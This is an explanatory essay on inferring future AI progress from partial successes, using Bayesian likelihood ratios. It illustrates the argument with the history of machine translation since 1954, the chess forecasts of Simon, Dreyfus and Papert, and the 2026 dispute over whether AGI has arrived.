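# Does Progress on One AI Capability Show That Harder Ones Are Near? Inference from Partial Success and Unknown Obstacles

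## What the argument says and how strong it is

Artificial intelligence (AI) research builds computer systems for tasks that people do by thinking, such as playing chess or translating a letter. Progress has been uneven across tasks. When a system masters one task, people often infer that harder ones will soon follow, and when it fails, they often infer that success is decades away or that no machine will ever manage it. Both inferences are about as old as the field, and both have led to well-known mistakes.

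In most such arguments, the harder task is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, however. A small group of researchers championed the term in the 1990s, but Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that many people now use it to mean a machine that surpasses humans, or one that is conscious. Some older definitions were met several years ago, while others require faculties that today's systems still lack.

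Most of the systems in the current debate are large language models. Developers train these programs on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and the trained models can answer questions, write computer code or solve mathematical problems. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures performance on those tasks. Whether it supports any conclusion about harder tasks is a separate question, which critics of AI raised long before language models existed.

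### The first-step fallacy

The first-step fallacy, a name that comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, is treating an early success as proof that the same approach will reach the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades, wrote a history of such fallacies in 2012. He argued that calling a result a first step already assumes that there is a last step and that the same approach leads to it. The result doesn't justify this assumption, because there may be an unknown obstacle, a problem that someone must solve to reach the goal but that nobody has yet identified. Dreyfus borrowed a comparison from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who thought that calling early AI programs progress towards intelligence was like crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards a moon landing.

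In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes the monkey comparison and lists the same mistake first among four that, in her view, make people overconfident about AI. The mistake is to believe that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She finds it in publicity that presented the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and the language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. She quotes Dreyfus's remark that, for people who believe in the continuum, "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Mitchell and Dreyfus both think the obstacle these people overlook is common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and other people. As of 2021, Mitchell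 thought nobody knew how to give a machine this knowledge.

*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a variant on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who climbs Mount Everest as a first step towards travelling to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon, but this obvious measure of progress has nothing to do with what the trip requires. A counterargument on the same page is that when the parts of the real problem haven't yet been identified, working on related problems may be the sensible way to identify them.

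These images persuade because everyone already knows that climbing and rocketry have almost nothing in common. Nobody knows whether the same is true of chess and general intelligence, or of conversation and general intelligence, and that is the point in dispute. The monkey is an example of improvement that leads nowhere near the goal, but deciding whether AI is another requires separate evidence.

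### Evidence short of proof

Debates about AI tend to confuse three inferences. The first is from success on a task A to the conclusion that a harder task B is near. The second is from failure at B to the conclusion that B is impossible. The third is from failure at B to the weaker conclusion that B is far off, which leaves open that B is possible. Dreyfus objects to the first, and a little probability theory is enough to show how much of it is sound.

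Let "near" mean that some system will do B within ten years, and "far" that none will. A system has just succeeded at A. That success supports "near" only so far as it was likelier to happen if B is near than if B is far. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this: it is the probability of the success if B is near, divided by the probability of the success if B is far. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

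odds of "near" after the success = odds of "near" before it × likelihood ratio

A forecaster who gives B a 20% chance of being near starts with odds of 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%, while a ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 20%. Equivalently, out of 100 possible futures, B is near in 20 and far in 80. If the system succeeds at A in 60% of the near futures and 30% of the far ones, it succeeds in 12 near futures and 24 far ones. B is therefore near in 12 of the 36 futures where the system succeeds, or a third.

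The success would prove that B is near only if it could not have happened with B far away, in which case the ratio would be infinite. It would be no evidence at all if it were equally likely either way. The monkey's climb is an example, since monkeys would have climbed trees whether the moon landing was ten years away or ten million. Most real cases will fall between these extremes, and in all of them it is true that the success "does not prove" that B is near. That phrase is compatible with a forecast of 33%, and also with the 71% that the same forecaster would reach if the ratio were 10.

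In the example, failure at A is also a bad sign for B. The system fails at A in 64 of the 100 futures, and B is near in only 8 of those, or 12.5%. A critic who would have counted failure at A as a bad sign for B therefore has to count success at A as a good sign.

In his abstract, Dreyfus starts from the claim that limited early success is no valid basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed, which is fair as a warning against confident prediction. A few lines later, he claims that there is no reason to think AI is making progress towards its goal at all, or even that the goal is possible. He has gone from denying that early success is proof to denying that it is evidence. The second claim follows only if every success in the history of the field has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the examples of the hill and the monkey don't establish that. Dreyfus also argued separately that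 AI researchers of the 1960s had doomed their project by adopting rationalist philosophy's picture of the mind as a store of features and rules. If he was right, the successes of rule-based programs may have had a ratio close to 1, but the same conclusion about systems that learn from data would need a new argument.

### What makes a success informative

The size of the ratio depends on why the system succeeded. It is larger if A and B share a mechanism, because a system that can do A then already has part of what B requires. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, writes that the main lesson he took from Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 was that chess can be won with techniques that do not easily generalise. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, looked to him like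 the product of fairly general techniques applied to one game, and he revised his views more than he had after Deep Blue.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, makes a bolder argument of the same type about language. He points out that predicting the next word takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. He suggests that language is therefore an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it leads to a much broader capacity. This isn't true of people, since brain damage can take away someone's language and leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. That is an empirical claim about the models, and we can be no more confident in the likelihood ratio he needs than we are in that claim.

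Transfer between tasks is more direct evidence, since people can observe it without knowing the mechanism. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig based a 2023 essay announcing AGI on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The opposite of transfer is what Mitchell describes as shortcut learning, in which a system gets the right answers by picking up statistical regularities in a test, without having the skill the test is named after. By 2021 the best systems had overtaken human scores on several tests of reading and language understanding, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. Where shortcuts are available, a high score is likely even if real reading comprehension is far away, so the ratio falls towards 1.

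A single method that improves on many tasks is better evidence than a separate program for each, but the successes add up only if they are more or less independent. Two independent successes with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 4, which raises the forecaster's probability from 20% to 50%. If the second success was bound to follow from the first, the probability rises only to 33%. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post from Second Thoughts, illustrates this with tennis. A player who wins the French Open, Wimbledon and the US Open is very impressive, but nobody expects her to win the Tour de France. According to the post, the celebrated AI results of the day, in handwriting recognition, reading comprehension and code generation, were alike in that a new employee could have done any of these tasks in the first five minutes on the job, in one pass and without knowing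 the context.

Yudkowsky also describes a selection effect, which he calls adverse selection. People are unsure how much thought each impressive task requires, so the tasks that machines master first will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. The first success on a list of supposedly hard tasks should therefore change a forecast less than the task's reputation suggests. Later successes should change it more if those tasks require different abilities.

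### Inferring from failure

Every attempt at B fails until the first success, so we would see only failures so far whether success comes next year or never. Showing that B is impossible takes an argument that covers every method anyone might try, and people who thought they had one have a poor record. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected examples in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a chapter of which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). Clarke sorts the mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the inescapable conclusion they point to. The astronomer Simon Newcomb thought he had all but demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. His article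 was circulating at about the time the Wright brothers were fitting an engine to an aircraft.

Clarke's rocket examples show more clearly where such arguments fail, because each calculation ruled out only one way of reaching the moon. In 1926 Professor Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to leave the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine holds less than 1,500, and he concluded that shooting anything at the moon was basically impossible. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a rocket burns its fuel near the ground and only the payload has to travel onward. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the moon would take a million tons at take-off for each pound of payload. Clarke puts the true figure at roughly one ton, because Campbell had assumed a wasteful path and a very low acceleration.

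Clarke does not accuse Newcomb of lacking imagination, since Newcomb allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might make flight practical. He reserves that criticism for people who have no idea what is coming. In a magazine article from about 1970, he gives the example of the British Post Office's chief engineer, who saw no use for the telephone in England because the country had plenty of messenger boys. It did not occur to the engineer that the telephone could do more than replace them.

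Clarke chose examples of pessimists who were wrong, so his collection can't show how often pessimists are wrong. He was also too optimistic himself, predicting in the article with the messenger boys that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably" arrive by 2001.

"Far off" is a more cautious conclusion than "impossible", and harder to refute. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody in the world knew how to build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket, and that he was confident nobody would for a very long time. The Soviet Union built a rocket of the necessary size and had a satellite in orbit by 1957. Yudkowsky has two closer parallels. Wilbur Wright, he reports, told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the two of them flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90%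 confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. (Yudkowsky believes that Fermi also said "fifty years" at some point in between, but he has lost the citation.)

On Yudkowsky's reading, neither man saw how to do the thing. An expert can be in that position fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before it, so it is weak evidence about the date, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose that leading experts see no way to do B in 95% of cases where B is more than ten years off, and in 80% of cases where it is nearer. The ratio is then 0.84, and learning that the experts see no way to do B lowers a 20% forecast that it is within ten years to about 17%. These percentages are made up, and two anecdotes are far too few to estimate the real ones. A ratio close to 1 doesn't support the optimists either. Yudkowsky himself says that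 people also called flight decades away when it was decades away.

He has other reasons to distrust confident predictions that AGI is far off. Researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have, and tools improve. When he asked on Twitter how far back you would have to go before a single student today could reproduce in a week anything the whole field could then do with neural networks, the most common answer was five years. At a conference where a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation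 would be automated, and their figure was 121 years. Readers of the essay objected that this second group had first answered questions about a series of individual occupations, which may have made their final estimate later. Even so, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is unreliable.

Failure is sometimes evidence that B is not near. If B were near, one might expect partial successes by now, or expect well-equipped teams that tried hard to have made progress. When the expected results are missing, the ratio falls well below 1. But this argument depends on knowing in advance what a near B would look like, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can know this for AGI. He therefore titled his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence." A fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving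 the building. He expects no such signal for AGI, only ambiguous signs that people will continue to disagree about.

### The dispute of 2026

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue that AGI is already here, not just near. The inference has the same form, with "has general intelligence" and "lacks it" in place of "near" and "far". According to Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, they require breadth across many fields and real depth within them, but not perfection or a body, since no human is perfect and the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a test of March 2025 judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the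 time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second is gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the top tier is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human reaches either. Chen, Belkin and their colleagues hold that leading models have passed the lower two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on this kind of evidence.

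Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and in a longer paper, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the longer paper they argue that benchmark performance is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They observe that developers increasingly train systems on the tests themselves or on very similar material, and that the systems then do worse in settings that differ only modestly. Both observations are good reasons for a lower likelihood ratio, because they explain how a system without general intelligence could score well. But the critics also write that similarity of behaviour alone "provides no insight" into whether a system has the processes needed for judgement and reliable generalisation, a step Dreyfus also took. They illustrate this with a classic experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs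 without, even when the pictures were new, though nobody credits pigeons with flexible reasoning. The experiment supports their point about sorting photographs, but it doesn't show whether a system that cannot reason flexibly would be just as likely as one that can to solve unfamiliar olympiad problems.

The best evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is behavioural. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often agreed. But on controversial sources with mixed or incomplete evidence, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. Researchers found this difference by examining behaviour more closely, so a well-chosen behavioural test can give insight after all. Part of the disagreement is also about what AGI means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues keep an older meaning, in which robustness in unfamiliar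 conditions is essential, while Chen and colleagues take the individual human, errors included, as the standard, so the two sides could agree on every test score and still disagree about AGI.

A third position rejects the scale on which both sides seem to place machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) start from what others call jaggedness, which is strong performance on some tasks alongside failure on others that people find no harder. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them into a single score is arbitrary. In humans, skill at IQ-test puzzles may correlate with wider abilities, which is why one impressive performance by a person is evidence about their other abilities. That correlation holds, at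 best, only in humans, so an observer who applies it to a machine is wrongly using a likelihood ratio drawn from humans.

The same reasoning also counters a criticism of machines. Tiny changes to a picture that a person can't see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it, and sceptics have concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and that nobody takes this as a sign that people lack general intelligence.

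They too claim more than their argument supports. Their abstract says that odd errors do not, on their own, demonstrate a lack of general intelligence, but their conclusion says that sceptics may not use failure on a single task as evidence against general intelligence and that enthusiasts may not use a single success as evidence for it. Jaggedness weakens the correlations between abilities, but unless it removes them altogether, one success still has a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1 and one failure a ratio somewhat below 1. Finding out how strong the correlations are in machines takes a record of what happened after particular successes and failures, not just a definition of intelligence. For AI, that record goes back to the 1950s.

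## Machine translation, 1954 to the present

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One came out as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content". IBM had developed the system with Georgetown University, where Leon Dostert ran the language institute. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page the next morning. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, calls the coverage probably the most influential publicity the field has ever received.

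The system had a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems and endings) and six rules. It translated about sixty sentences, most of them on organic chemistry. The rules used code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. In Russian, for example, the rank of major general is "general major". The entry for "general" carried the code 21, and the entry for "major" carried 110. When the computer reached a 110, it searched back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

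Dostert said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, but he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" automatic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the vocabulary of the demonstration with only about 17 times the rules, so he was assuming that language would become easier to describe as the system grew.

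The demonstration was poor evidence for this forecast. Its designers chose the sentences and wrote the dictionary and the rules, so the computer would have translated those sentences whether general translation was five years away or fifty. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio was close to 1. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes, at second hand, a slightly harder test of a later Georgetown system. At a demonstration, the system translated mostly chemical texts that its developers had analysed beforehand. When they gave it a text for which they had prepared the vocabulary but not the sentence structure, the output was far from high quality and sometimes ungrammatical. Bar-Hillel wanted either an outside body to choose the test material or the developers to publish the whole program.

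### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1951 and organised the field's first conference there in 1952. He estimated that the equivalent of three people worldwide then worked on the subject full-time. By the end of 1958 there were between 200 and 250, and research cost about three million dollars a year. He toured most of the main American centres that autumn and became convinced that their usual goal, fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human's, was unreasonable. Early progress had made many researchers feel that a working system was near. He wrote that they had solved many problems, but that these were the simplest ones.

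An appendix to the survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, explains how partial success misleads. Many Russian words have more than one English translation, so a sentence of twenty words may have tens of thousands of possible renderings. Suppose a program settles sixteen words and leaves four with three translations each. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings, and the program seems to have done more than 99% of the work. Bar-Hillel thought most of the work remained, because the choices still to be made were the hard ones. He used a borrowed name, the "80% fallacy", for the mistake of overlooking that the last 20% takes many times the effort of the first 80%. He believed that no amount of effort would deal with the last few percent.

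The appendix is best known for its example of an ambiguous word. A boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it, and then comes the sentence, "The box was in the pen." Even if "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, grammar doesn't settle which is meant, since both are nouns that fit the sentence, and a dictionary just lists both.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the research, thought that the surrounding words would settle such cases if one looked at enough of them. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers, because they already know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Macklovitch (1996) points out in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* that readers also have to reason from this knowledge, using the fact that if one thing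 is in another, it is normally the smaller of the two. Word associations can't replace this reasoning. A program that chooses the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why they couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference when a person would.

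He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might contain none. He thought this made no difference, since a human editor would have to check the output as long as they occurred at all. This is the weakest step in the argument. Elsewhere in the survey, he set the standard at an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. A program that occasionally misread "pen" could still meet that standard if such sentences were rare enough.

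Bar-Hillel claimed that early success had not shown that the goal was near, that the obstacle was knowledge of the world, and that nobody could overcome it. These claims can be judged separately. He stated the last one at different strengths, saying in one place that full automation was out of the question for the foreseeable future and in another that no "imaginable" program could interpret the sentence about the pen.

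### The forecast that failed

Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first step fallacy". Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) reports that Bar-Hillel explained "the fallacy of the first step" in a talk to the American Society for Cybernetics in October 1967. As Forbes summarises it, getting a machine to do a task badly is usually a far smaller step than getting it from there to doing the task correctly. Both accounts are second-hand, and the 1960 appendix contains the idea but not the phrase.

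Bar-Hillel's example in the talk was a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, which doesn't show that it can play the rest. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had praised a chess program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt, and Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been proved wrong. He later played the program himself at MIT. It replied by the book within a second or so until the tenth move, when he deliberately made a move that no expert would recommend. The program took about a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win. Good opening moves are weak evidence of chess skill if a program can produce them by following the book.

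The systems Dostert had forecast did not appear within his five years. Oettinger (1963), who worked on translation at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique. By then the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research for about a decade, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reviewed the results. It reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the foreseeable future, and favoured spending on aids for human translators and on basic research into language. A drastic cut in funding followed, according to Asia Times.

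Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, had already explained how rough machine translation could waste more time than it saved. If a hundred scientists each need twelve minutes to read a page of it, but only six to read a human translation, together they lose ten hours to save a translator about two.

His first claim was right, because adding more rules turned out to be the wrong approach. The failed forecast alone doesn't prove the claim, since a forecast can fail even when the evidence for it was good. Dostert had expected the number of rules to grow more slowly than the vocabulary. But Bar-Hillel (1962), in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, reported that closer approximations to real grammar required a number of rules he called astronomic, at least with the type of grammar most groups used. One of the best programs had recently taken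 twelve minutes to analyse a 35-word sentence, and it still left several analyses to choose from. The methods that finally worked were not developed from the six rules of 1954.

His second claim also held up well. When Macklovitch checked the predictions in 1995, everyone in the field accepted that a program for unrestricted text needs some knowledge of the world. Several research systems could draw the necessary inferences, but only in toy domains. Macklovitch thought 5% was a generous estimate of machine translation's share of the market. It competed with human translators only where the subject was very narrow, as with the Canadian weather system METEO, or where readers would accept lower quality. He judged that the main obstacle was the same as it had been 35 years earlier.

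### How the obstacle gave way

By then, researchers had already begun on a different approach. Around 1990 a group at IBM stopped writing rules and estimated probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is the probability of e as a piece of English, and the second is the probability that f would be its French counterpart. By Bayes' rule, the sentence e with the highest product is the most probable translation. No one had to program in the meanings of words. These statistical systems processed only a few words at a time, which was enough to translate common phrases well but gave them little information for translating a sentence like the one about the pen.

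Neural translation began replacing earlier systems in the major online services around 2016. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the rest of the sentence. A network learns these adjustments from millions of translated sentences. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and its inventors first tested it on translation.

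Language models could then learn from text that had not been translated. A model trained on books and web pages learns a good deal about toy boxes and playpens, because people write about them. The passage about John doesn't give the size of a playpen, but other texts do. The model also doesn't need a separate entry for every fact about the eight chairs, since it can produce the answer when asked. In effect, Weaver was right that context could settle the meaning for a machine, though the machine also needed knowledge from outside the passage, as Bar-Hillel had said.

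Current models interpret "The box was in the pen" correctly and can explain the answer by the sizes of the objects. The sentence is now a poor test, because writers have discussed it for over sixty years and a model may have learned the answer from them. Bar-Hillel himself refused to count a procedure that would fail on the next example. Ordinary use is stronger evidence, because models constantly process new sentences that require the same kind of knowledge and usually choose a sensible reading.

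The remaining failures partly result from the method. A model learns a language from text, so it translates less well to and from languages with little text available, which include most of the world's languages. Its errors can also be hard to notice. In 1960 some groups were willing to accept smooth output that was right about 95% of the time, and Bar-Hillel warned that this would be low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise", since readers would have little sign that anything was wrong. Fluent mistranslations pose the same problem today, so contracts and medical instructions still warrant the human editor he recommended. Programs cannot yet match a professional translator in every language and every kind of text without human help. But Bar-Hillel thought this impossible because programs could not use knowledge of the world to settle what a word means, and now they can.

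### Why he ruled out learning

In the appendix, Bar-Hillel argued roughly as if a machine could have only the knowledge that people wrote into it by hand, but he had considered learning years earlier. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic, accurate translation would take storage for trillions of bits, programs that became much more efficient by learning, or some combination of the two. This was a good guess, since the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, learned the values of its 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 2.8 trillion bits if each is stored in 16 bits.

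In 1960 Bar-Hillel still thought that anyone who pursued full automation would end up studying learning machines. Two years later, in the *Four Lectures*, he rejected these machines too. His main example was a program that improved at checkers with practice. Its inventor had given it the complete rules and a good set of strategies, and it learned only how to rank the strategies. Bar-Hillel concluded that nobody could extrapolate from this to translation, which was a sound objection to a first-step argument. He also dismissed the idea that a computer might discover grammar by going over large texts, saying that "induction" was nothing but a magic word here, but language models do learn grammar this way, by a form of induction.

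Bar-Hillel supported this by pointing to how children learn language. By the age of four or five, a child has almost mastered the grammar of its language after hearing and speaking a few hundred thousand utterances at most. He thought this was possible only because evolution had given the human brain a special structure for language, which computers lacked. Even if he was right about the brain, the argument shows only that a machine without that structure could not learn from so few utterances, whereas today's models train on trillions of words.

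In the lectures he was careful to rule out only learning machines "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles". In the article of the same year he wrote that the field was unlikely to escape its impasse without a radical change of approach. Learning from text on this scale was such a change. But he also wrote in the article that fully automatic translation will "never" approach the quality of qualified human translators, which doesn't follow from the shortcomings of the methods known in 1962. Bickerton's calculation about the moon has the same flaw, because it ruled out only one way of getting there.

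His argument assumed that people must understand an ability before they can build a machine that has it. He wrote that computers could calculate because people knew the algorithms for calculation and how to feed them in, but that nothing of the kind was known for language. He was still arguing this way in 1967. According to Forbes, he said that year that we might be able to build a machine that conversed intelligently if we knew what enables people to do it. Language model developers lacked that knowledge, but they had a general method of learning, far more text than any child hears, and computers large enough to use it.

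## Chess and Go

The designers of the 1954 translation system also chose the sentences for its demonstration. Chess is a stricter test of a program because the opponent chooses half the moves and the rules determine who has won. Some early forecasts about chess were also specific enough that they could be proved wrong.

### The ten-year prediction

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk, which presented their joint work, as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the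 form of computer programs.

Simon and Newell based their forecast on a theory of problem solving. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead six moves, three by each side, means considering 30⁶, or about 729 million, sequences. A program can avoid most of this work by using heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising moves but may miss a good one. Simon and Newell believed that people think this way. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they wrote that they now had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, and that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to humans alone. In the version quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Simon also relied on how fast research was progressing.

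The progress was real but limited. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, describes a program at Los Alamos that had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board, and another that had played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. A chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. The three had also written the Logic Theorist, which used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a logic textbook. But the logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics, so the Logic Theorist's success was weak evidence that heuristics were the way to build a chess champion.

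No program was close to the championship in 1967. A computer first beat the world champion in a match forty years after Simon's talk, mostly by searching on a scale he had thought heuristics would make unnecessary.

### What Dreyfus claimed

Dreyfus thought the programs lacked good players' ability to notice what matters on the board without checking everything. He quoted a player thinking aloud, who noticed an undefended rook and then worked through ways to attack it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move. In his view, cues from all over the board guide a player's attention without the player examining them one by one. Programs could only count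 out, so in chess they had to search far too many moves or discard some good ones.

He concluded from this that intelligent activities do not lie on a single continuum. He put checkers in a class that computers could manage, and chess and Go in a harder one that required "global intuition and detailed counting out".

Readers still disagree about whether Dreyfus was calling machine mastery of chess impossible. Brey (2001) reads him as saying that the researchers were on completely the wrong track in trying to simulate human intelligence, which would leave other methods open. Parts of Dreyfus's report support a moderate reading. The remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" describes the programs of 1965. When he objected that heuristics discard winning moves, he conceded that for chess "this is only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle calculate the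 whole game. He also wrote that only experiments could determine how much progress faster machines and cleverer heuristics would bring.

Elsewhere he went further, arguing that if programmers kept refining how a program evaluates positions, its limits would become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He wrote in his summary that significant developments in the two harder areas, one of which contains chess, "must await computers of an entirely different sort". So although he didn't think a machine champion logically impossible, he denied that digital computers would make significant progress towards one, and he didn't limit this claim to the programs of his day. Digital computers later surpassed the best human chess players.

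In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described his target more narrowly. He wrote that his work since 1965 had been an attempt to justify his intuition that AI built from facts and rules would fail, and that this failure did not prove such AI impossible. By then he welcomed neural networks as an alternative, although they run on digital computers, which he had ruled out in his 1965 report.

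### Papert's reply

In 1967 Seymour Papert of MIT arranged a game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, the chess program by Richard Greenblatt that Bar-Hillel also played. Dreyfus lost. Papert (1968) reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that a newsletter reprinted the game with Dreyfus's line about amateur chess as the only comment, and that Dreyfus protested he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert admitted that he was scoring a debating point. A win over one philosopher is hardly evidence that a program could beat a world champion, but it shows how quickly a description of current programs can go out of date.

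Papert's more serious complaint was that a program's failure at chess doesn't by itself show that chess is beyond computers. The program may play badly because its programmer made mistakes or because the computer is too small. He thought the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Dreyfus had also never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

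Dreyfus's contrast between chess and checkers failed because of the same neglect of quantities. He wrote that a checkers program can explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. Papert pointed out that this is absurd even with five possible moves per turn, fewer than the real average of about seven. Twenty moves would then produce 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences, and a program that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a move. Checkers programs were playing well without exhaustive search, so Dreyfus could not attribute their success to it.

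Papert also accused Dreyfus of declaring procedures impossible because he couldn't think of one. Dreyfus had argued that a program cannot settle the meaning of a word from its context, because it would have to settle the other words first, and they depend on this one. Papert answered with two equations:

x + y = 101  
x − y = 99

Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, although Dreyfus's reasoning implies that finding either x or y would require finding the other first. Neural translation also determines the words of a sentence together.

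The memo's most useful part for forecasting is its list of barriers that might stop a project. A Turing barrier is something no finite machine can do. A theory barrier is a gap in what researchers know, an economic barrier is a lack of money or computer memory, and a people barrier is a shortage of talented researchers. A failed experiment looks much the same whichever barrier caused it, but only a Turing barrier is permanent. Dreyfus inferred a permanent barrier without ruling out the others. Papert expected any truly intelligent system to be large, so he thought the failures of small experiments proved very little. He was right, but an optimist can use the same excuse for any failure, however large the experiment.

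The argument continued for decades. In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), John McCarthy, another founder of the field, agreed that nobody had solved the problem of giving machines common sense, but said this did not prove the problem unsolvable. He had proposed work on it in 1958 and had always thought it would probably be hard.

### Levy's bet

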